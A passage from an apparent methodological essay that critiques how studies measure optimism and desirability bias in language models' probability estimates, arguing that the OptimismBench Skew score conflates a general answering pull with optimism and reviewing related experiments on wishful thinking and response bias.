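| Both complements are raised only when the prompt contains a wish | Reaction to the stakes or to a longer prompt | Use a ticket that pays whichever team wins |
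| The wanted outcome is raised and its complement lowered, and both changes reverse with the wish | Desirability effect, or attention to the team on the ticket | Add tickets that cost money |
| The good outcome is raised and its complement lowered, whatever anyone wants | Belief, or a default preference | The crossed design cannot separate these |
| The sum is too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones | The model sometimes overlooks "not" | Ask the model to restate the outcome beside its number |
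| The effect is present only with "not" | A problem with reading the question | Name the complement directly, as in "Easton wins" |
| A difference between good and bad outcomes vanishes with neutral labels | Response to pleasant or unpleasant words | Reverse the wish while keeping the words fixed |
| An effect that reversed with the wish vanishes with neutral labels | Wording that echoes the wish, or failure to connect the label with the wanted outcome | Ask which label would leave Rosa better off |
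| The effect appears in yes/no predictions but not in stated probabilities | Tie-breaking in favour of the wanted outcome | Use items in which the wanted outcome is less likely |
| The effect is present near 50% and absent near 0% or 100% | Saturation or a ceiling | Compare the effect in log-odds and add moderate items |
| The effect depends on leaving out refusals or answers of 50 | Selection of the answers | Compare their frequency between wishes |
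| There is no visible effect, but the interval is wide | Too few items | Add items and repeat the equivalence test |

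## Judging published findings of optimism in language models

The exam question in the earlier examples comes from *OptimismBench*, a set of probability questions that Cho and Koshiyama published in July 2026. They tested 16 models from eight companies and concluded that 14 are optimistic and the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are pessimistic. However, the score they used to classify the models cannot detect optimism.

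The benchmark has 60 short scenarios about everyday life, studying, work projects, business, public policy and healthy habits. For each one, a model estimates the probability of a good outcome and, in a separate query, the probability that this outcome does not happen. The score, called *Skew*, is

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

Removing the brackets gives P(good) + P(bad) − 100, the sum excess in percentage points. As in the complement check, the belief and the desirability shift cancel, leaving twice the answering pull plus any wording shifts.

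A model with desirability bias can therefore score zero. If it believes the good outcome is 50% likely and the bias shifts its answers by 15 points, it gives 65% to the good outcome and 35% to the bad one, which sum to 100%. If a second model has the same belief and no desirability bias, but adds five points to every answer, it gives 55% to both outcomes. Its Skew is +10, the same as GPT-5.4's, and the benchmark labels it optimistic.

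On the exam question, GPT-5.4's answers of 72 and 20 make a Skew of −8, which Cho and Koshiyama's paper calls a pessimistic response. By the same measure, the model described in their abstract is also pessimistic. It gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which makes a Skew of −15. But a 15% chance of failure implies an 85% chance of success, so both answers favour the startup. The Skew is negative because the second answer favours the startup even more than the first.

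### Recalculating the results for six models

Cho and Koshiyama report separate average answers to the good and bad questions for six of the models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last two columns below show the answering pull and the part of the answers that remains without it. Both are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Label in the paper | Mean for good outcomes | Mean for bad outcomes | Answering pull | Good outcome, pull removed |
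|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Optimistic | 57.3 | 55.8 | +6.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Optimistic | 54.2 | 55.5 | +4.9 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Optimistic | 49.8 | 56.4 | +3.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Optimistic | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Optimistic | 48.1 | 55.6 | +1.9 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pessimistic | 43.4 | 48.9 | −3.9 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all labelled optimistic, although they give bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. With the pull removed, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5 give good outcomes slightly lower probabilities than Sonnet 4.6, which has the most pessimistic score of the 16 models. The differences in the last column are too small to support a new ranking, but they show that the old ranking does not depend on the probabilities the models give good outcomes once the pull is removed.

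The last column averages the answer about the good outcome with 100 minus the answer about the bad one. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) uses the same correction in simulations where agents update their opinions after seeing one another's estimates. Each agent answers about a claim in both directions, and the other agents see only the average.

The corrected figures don't measure optimism either, because the scenarios are invented and there are no real outcomes to compare the estimates with. All six models would be too optimistic if good outcomes happened in 40% of such cases, and too pessimistic if they happened in 55%. The recalculation therefore shows only that the benchmark has not measured optimism, and the models may still be optimistic.

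The averages are also somewhat inexact. Cho and Koshiyama removed every answer of exactly 50, which pushes the remaining averages slightly away from 50. For GPT-5.4 mini, they report averages of 56.7 and 56.4 elsewhere in the paper instead of 57.3 and 55.8. The 56.7 and 56.4 averages would lower the model's corrected figure from 50.8 to about 50.2.

### The authors' own account of joint inflation

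Cho and Koshiyama noticed that some models raise both answers, which they call *compound overclaim*. They attribute GPT-5.4 mini's positive score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". They also describe Skew as a measure of internal coherence and advise readers to use it mainly for comparing models. These statements are accurate, but they contradict the headline result that 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, are optimistic.

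The paper also contains a better classification, which defines classical optimism as an average above 50 for good outcomes and below 50 for bad ones, and pessimism as the reverse. None of the six models fits the definition of optimism. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the definition of pessimism, although the main results list both as optimistic. Sonnet 4.6 is below 50 for both good and bad outcomes, a pattern the paper calls compound underclaim.

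This classification still treats 50 as the correct average. On that basis, Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet's estimates for bad outcomes as nearly accurate and say that it underestimates opportunities. But Sonnet's averages of 43.4 for good outcomes and 48.9 for bad ones would also result from a belief of 47.3 in the good outcome and a pull that lowers every answer by 3.9 points. In that case, the underestimation would not be specific to opportunities.

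The paper reports only the sum for the other ten models, so readers can't reclassify them from the published tables. However, Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, and anyone can calculate the two averages from them.

Skew also exaggerates differences between models, because it counts the pull twice. On questions about healthy habits, GPT-5.4 mini has a Skew of +19.9 and Sonnet 4.6 a Skew of −10.2. The sums of their answers therefore differ by 30 percentage points, and their single answers differ by about 15 on average. The paper mistakenly gives 30 points as the difference between the two models' answers to such a question.

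### What the controls rule out

**Stated base rates.** Fifteen extra questions state the probability or make it easy to calculate, such as the chance of admission to a course that accepts 25% of applicants. All the models gave the right number, and the average Skew was zero. This shows that they understood the scale and could handle a simple "not". A model that overlooked "not" would have answered 25 to both the admission question and its negation, for a Skew of −50. These results do not rule out a yes-bias in the main scenarios, because a bias can disappear when a model can copy or calculate the answer. In Jhang's experiment, for example, the gap between two framings disappeared once the models wrote out the arithmetic.

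**Changing who is in the situation.** To test whether the models flattered the user, Cho and Koshiyama described the same situation as belonging to a stranger, to "you" or to a close friend. The results changed by less than two points. If this refers to Skew, the test could not have worked. A flattering model might give 60% for success and 40% for failure when the situation is a stranger's, and 70% and 30% when it is the user's. Skew would be zero both times, even though the estimate of success rose by ten points. The test also includes nobody who wants the opposite outcome, since strangers, users and friends all presumably want to pass their exams.

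A prompt warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems overestimate the probability of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones. A model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its answer about the good outcome and raise its answer about the bad one by the same amount, which would leave Skew unchanged. A Skew that persists after the warning is therefore not evidence of deep-seated optimism.

The paper also compares two different quantities when it says that a 3.6-point fall in the average answer removes about a third of GPT-5.4's Skew of 10. If the answers to both questions fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2, or nearly three quarters. The average also started at 49.5, whereas a Skew of +10 should give an average of 55 over both questions, so this test probably covered a different set of answers.

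**Adding a sentence of good or bad news.** One encouraging sentence, such as one saying that the student has already solved several practice questions, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. Such sentences are evidence about the outcome, so a good forecaster should respond to them, and the shifts don't measure the effect of a wish. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative, but Skew depends on the sum of the two answers, which doesn't change when good news raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

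The comparison between languages is more informative. In the six languages with fully translated prompts, GPT-5.4's Skew was between +9.0 and +11.5, and Sonnet's was between −7.7 and −9.1, so a quirk of the English word "not" is unlikely to explain the scores. Each model seems to have a stable tendency to give high or low numbers, whatever the language.

The prompt includes an instruction to estimate the probability "regardless of whether it would be a good or bad outcome", which makes the test less likely to find a desirability effect. An experimenter who wants to know how models behave in ordinary use should leave this instruction out, or run the test both with and without it.

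The choice of scenarios may also have affected the results. The authors replaced scenarios on which the models nearly agreed, which tends to make the models look more different from one another. They also reviewed scenarios where the sum of the two answers differed from 100 by more than 20 points on average. This is a sensible way to catch badly worded pairs, but any resulting changes would also have limited the size of the effect the benchmark was built to measure.

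### Rereading the effect of chatbot training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the training sets the direction of a model's optimism.

Skew is easier to interpret after converting it into an average answer. Because the good and bad outcomes are complements, a coherent model's answers average exactly 50. Any other model's answers average 50 plus half its Skew:

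| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Average answer before | Average answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | 58 | 50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | 44 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | 33 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 48 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | 41 | 68 |

After chatbot training, Gemma 2 2B gave events and their complements an average probability of 68%, when the average should be 50%. Calling this optimism would be misleading, because the model overestimated the probability of bad outcomes as well as good ones.

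Read this way, the result still suggests that chatbot training can change a model's answering pull by 20 points or more (half of Gemma's change of 53.5 is about 27), and that the direction depends on the developer's methods. It also fits the finding by Cheung and colleagues that Llama 3.1 showed a no-bias after chatbot training but not before. That change was in the opposite direction, but their questions asked for "yes" or "no" instead of a number.

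The evidence has some weaknesses. Only 58–63% of the answers the two Llama 3.1 models gave before chatbot training were readable, and only 11% of a Mistral model's were. The Qwen models also share much of their training, as do the Llama models, so five changes in the same direction are not five independent results. Two of the five Qwen models moved further from zero, including Qwen3 4B, which went from +0.4 to −15.5, although according to the paper's introduction training "compresses bias" in all five.

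### The questions that are missing

In every scenario of the benchmark, the good question uses a plain statement and the bad question adds "not", as in "passes" and "does not pass", so goodness, polarity and negation always change together. In the symbols used for the four exam questions, the sum excess is 2*a* + 2*w* + *n*. A Skew of 10 points could come from an answering pull of 5 points, a shift of 5 points for the pleasant word "pass", a negation shift of 10 points, or a mixture of these.

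Adding questions with "fails" and "does not fail" would complete the four-question set described earlier, which separates these three influences. For 60 scenarios, 16 models and ten runs, the two extra questions would take 19,200 calls.

Rewording the complement can also change the conclusion. When Li and colleagues used "not" in the complement, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from one by 0.064 on average, mostly because it was too high. When the complement instead named the other two of the three labels, the average difference was 0.054, but sums above and below one nearly cancelled, so the average sum was only 0.004 too high. An experimenter who used only the first wording would have reported a yes-bias that the results from the second wording do not confirm.

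The benchmark also needs pairs in which neither outcome is good or bad, such as the earlier question about whether the next animal adopted from a shelter will be a dog. If GPT-5.4's two answers also add up to 110 on these pairs, its Skew has nothing to do with good outcomes. If they add up to 100, the Skew depends on something about good and bad outcomes, and the next step is to test whether that is the wording or the stakes.

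Even this larger set of questions could not show a desirability effect, because everyone in the scenarios wants the same outcome. Showing one would require some versions in which a person with no influence over the result hopes that the student will not pass.

**Recommendations and risks.** A pilot with seven models and ten scenarios applied the Skew formula to two other kinds of rating. When the models rated how strongly they recommended an action and its alternative, six of the seven scored between −13 and −70, which the authors read as caution. When they rated the importance of opportunities and risks, all seven scored between +16 and +42, which the authors read as optimism. But neither pair of ratings has to sum to 100. A model that recommends both options weakly, at 30 each, gets −40, and one that considers an opportunity and a risk equally important, at 65 each, gets +30. So the opposite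 signs don't show that a model is cautious in one task and optimistic in the other.

### Experiments that changed the wish

Yongsatianchot and Marsella kept the question the same and changed what the character wanted, which the benchmark does not do. Their football prompts always ask for the probability that the Orlando Sharks will beat the Miami Dolphins, but the character is a "die-hard" Sharks fan in some versions and a die-hard Dolphins fan in others. The belief about the game and any bias in how the model answers the question are the same in both versions, so half the difference between the answers estimates the desirability shift.

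Their first experiment used four models and four settings: an urn, a hurricane, a football match and a match in quidditch, the sport from the Harry Potter books. The prompt stated that the probability was 25%, 50% or 75%. A second experiment, only with the urn and a stated probability of 50%, added six models and told some characters, "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." The clearest results at 50% were these, with half-differences and midpoints calculated from the published averages:

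| Model and setting | Wanted | Unwanted | Half the difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 66.5 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 62.5 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 3, urn, hopeful character | 65.7 | 35.5 | 15.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn, hopeful character | 61.5 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 50.0 |
| Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, urn, hopeful character | 52.5 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 48.8 |

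A yes-bias cannot explain these large shifts, because it would raise both answers and move their midpoint above 50 without separating them. Honest differences in belief cannot explain them either, since the stated probability was the same each time.

It is harder to tell whether the wishful thinking belongs to the model or to the character it was told to play. In the first experiment, both clear cases appeared only when the model was told to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional from Florida. The same models showed no clear pattern when told only to imagine themselves in the situation. In the urn experiment, the prompt for hopeful characters also told the model to consider human biases and to let the character's emotions guide its actions, so a model that answers 65 instead of 50 is following its instructions.

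Yongsatianchot and Marsella asked whether language models can simulate people, and they conclude that the models do so only with explicit guidance. Their results show that some models can portray a hopeful fan, but give little reason to think that the same models would overestimate the chances of a user's favourite team, and Yongsatianchot and Marsella do not claim that they would.

Research on motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits them, suggests a similar pattern. Dash, Reymond and colleagues found such reasoning in models assigned one of eight personas (*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*). *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political studies with seven models and found that "base" models did not appear to reason as the human participants had. The two papers used different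 tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Checking the prompts

The appendix to Yongsatianchot and Marsella's paper prints the wording of each condition, and the settings turn out to differ in quality.

The urn test is the best controlled. A blue ball either wins the character $10,000 or costs them the $10,000 they already have. Both versions of the prompt draw attention to blue, so attention to the named colour cannot explain the gap between the answers. However, in the hopeful condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Opus 3 also gave blue a probability above 50% when no money was at stake, and their replies mentioned feeling optimistic. They may have treated blue as the colour to hope for because the question asked about it. Asking about the pink ball as well would show whether the hopeful condition raises the estimate for whichever colour the question names.

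In the sports settings, the prompt names the team the character supports, so the team the character wants to win is also the one the prompt draws attention to. A control could describe a character who dislikes the Dolphins, which makes a Sharks win desirable without naming the Sharks.

The hurricane prompts barely change how much the character wants the hurricane to hit. In the "desirable" version the character has already evacuated, and in the "undesirable" one the character has decided to stay at home. But someone who has evacuated still doesn't want a hurricane to hit their home. The decision to evacuate may also be evidence that a hit is likely, because people are more likely to leave when the danger is greater. A model could reasonably give a higher estimate for the evacuee, and the experiment would count this as wishful thinking. The lack of a clear effect in this setting is therefore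 weak evidence about whether models resist wishful thinking.

Each setting is also represented by only one scenario. Sonnet 3.7's average of 66.5 over ten repetitions has a 95% interval from 63.9 to 69.1, but that interval covers only random variation on one football prompt. It doesn't show how far the model would shift for other matches, let alone for elections or illnesses. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones.

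### An estimate of 26% for a 75% chance

DeepSeek V3 produced the most extreme number in the study. A commentator put the Griffins' chance of winning the quidditch match at 75%. The model's estimates averaged 26% when it played a passionate supporter of the opposing Thunderbirds. If this result is taken at face value, the character's wish lowered the estimate by 49 points.

The other results make this hard to believe:

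| Stated chance that the Griffins win | Answer as a Griffins fan | Answer as a Thunderbirds fan |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.0 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 33.0 |
| 75% | 82.5 | 26.0 |

The Thunderbirds fan's estimate fell from 33 to 26 as the Griffins' stated chance rose from 50% to 75%. In log-odds, supporting the Thunderbirds lowered the answer by 0.5 in the first row and 0.7 in the second, but by 2.1 in the third. A shift of 0.7 in the third row would have given an answer of about 60.

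A more likely explanation is that the model often gave its own team's chance of winning. If the Griffins have a 75% chance, the Thunderbirds have 25%. The published interval, from 24.7 to 27.3, fits this well. Eight answers of 25 and two of 30 would average 26 and produce exactly that interval.

The prompt states the Griffins' chance and then clearly asks for the probability that the Griffins will win. The explanation that the model answered for its own team doesn't fit every row, because a model that always did so would have given about 75 in the first row instead of 16.5. The model may confuse the teams only when the one it supports is the underdog. Reading the ten replies would show which team each number refers to, as would a prompt that asked the model to name the team beside its number.

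This doubt affects the estimated size of the effect. Half the difference is 28.3 points at a stated chance of 75%, 14.8 at 50% and 11.8 at 25%. Averaging the three gives a shift of 18 points, much of which may come from answers about the wrong team.

### A test that compares the model with other people

Malberg and colleagues included optimism among the 30 biases in their 2024 comparison of 20 models. They describe a good or bad situation and ask the model how likely an unspecified person is to face it. In a second prompt, they ask how likely the model itself is to face it. They count a model as optimistic if it rates good situations as more likely for itself than for the other person, and bad ones as less likely.

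Psychologists call this *comparative optimism*. The design controls for yes-bias well, because both prompts ask about the same situation and a bias that shifts both answers equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other. However, the evidence differs between the prompts. A language model cannot fall ill or lose a pension, so a lower estimate for itself than for a person is justified. If it answers 30% for the person and 0% for itself, it is being accurate but gets the highest possible score for optimism.

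The score also divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer, so a gap of ten points counts as 0.17 when the answers are 50% and 60%, but as 0.50 when they are 10% and 20%. GPT-4o's score was 0.14, which could mean answers of 43% and 50%. Averaged over all the models, optimism was only the 24th strongest of the 30 biases in the study. Since the test changes the person in the question and not how desirable the event is, neither a high score nor a low one would be much evidence for or against desirability bias.

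### Reverse-coded items in personality tests

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out yes-bias by reversing the questions. They gave models a personality test with 100 statements to rate from 1 to 5. When GPT-4 saw 20 statements at once instead of one, its scores moved by an average of 0.82 points in the flattering direction. It appeared more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic. The likely reason is that several statements together are recognizable as a personality test.

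Salecha and colleagues studied social desirability (making a good impression) rather than forecasting, but they also had to separate the effect from yes-bias. They wrote one version of the test in which every statement was reversed and another in which none was. The shift toward desirable answers was 0.37 points with the reversed statements and 0.76 with the others. They concluded that yes-bias could not explain the whole effect.

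The conclusion is right, and the paper's figures allow a further check. If seeing more statements moves GPT-4 towards flattering answers by *D* and towards agreement by *Y*, the average shift without reversed statements is *D* + 0.6*Y*, because agreement adds to the flattering shift for four traits and reduces it for neuroticism. With only reversed statements, the average shift is *D* − 0.6*Y*. The reported shifts of 0.76 and 0.37 then imply that *D* is about 0.57 and *Y* about 0.33. In the standard test, which mixes both kinds of statement, the effects of agreement should largely cancel and leave a shift of about 0.57, but the actual shift was 0.81. Yes-bias therefore doesn't fully explain why reversal weakened the effect. The reversed statements contained negations, and GPT-4 may have responded less consistently to them.

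Okada and colleagues later avoided agree-or-disagree questions by having models choose between two statements about different traits, matched to be about equally flattering. Neither a yes-bias nor a preference for flattering statements then favours one over the other. A forecasting study could similarly ask which of two equally welcome events is more likely.

### Separating pull from content across many models

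Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) make the most thorough use of reversed items, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models tests of personality and willingness to take risks, and compared the results with those of large groups of people. They used the same arithmetic as the complement check. Half the difference between a model's answers to ordinary and reversed items estimates the trait, and half the sum estimates the response bias.

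If models really differ in neuroticism, those that agree more with items like "I worry about things" should agree less with items like "I keep my cool", so the correlation between the two kinds of item should be negative across models. It was −0.82 among 20,993 people but +0.68 among the models, because some models gave high ratings to everything and others gave low ones. Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people.

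When Meyer and colleagues left out the reversed items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by at most 0.08, so misread negation did not cause the bias. The bias was smaller in commercial models than in open ones, but it did not disappear. It also went in both directions, much as the scores in *OptimismBench* do.

The same test can be applied to the benchmark's data. If models differed mainly in optimism, those with higher estimates for good outcomes would have lower estimates for bad ones. But across the six models with published averages, the correlation between the two estimates is +0.51, and a general tendency to give high or low estimates, whether outcomes are good or bad, accounts for about 73% of the variation between models. Six models are far too few for a firm result, but the released responses would allow the same calculation for all 16.
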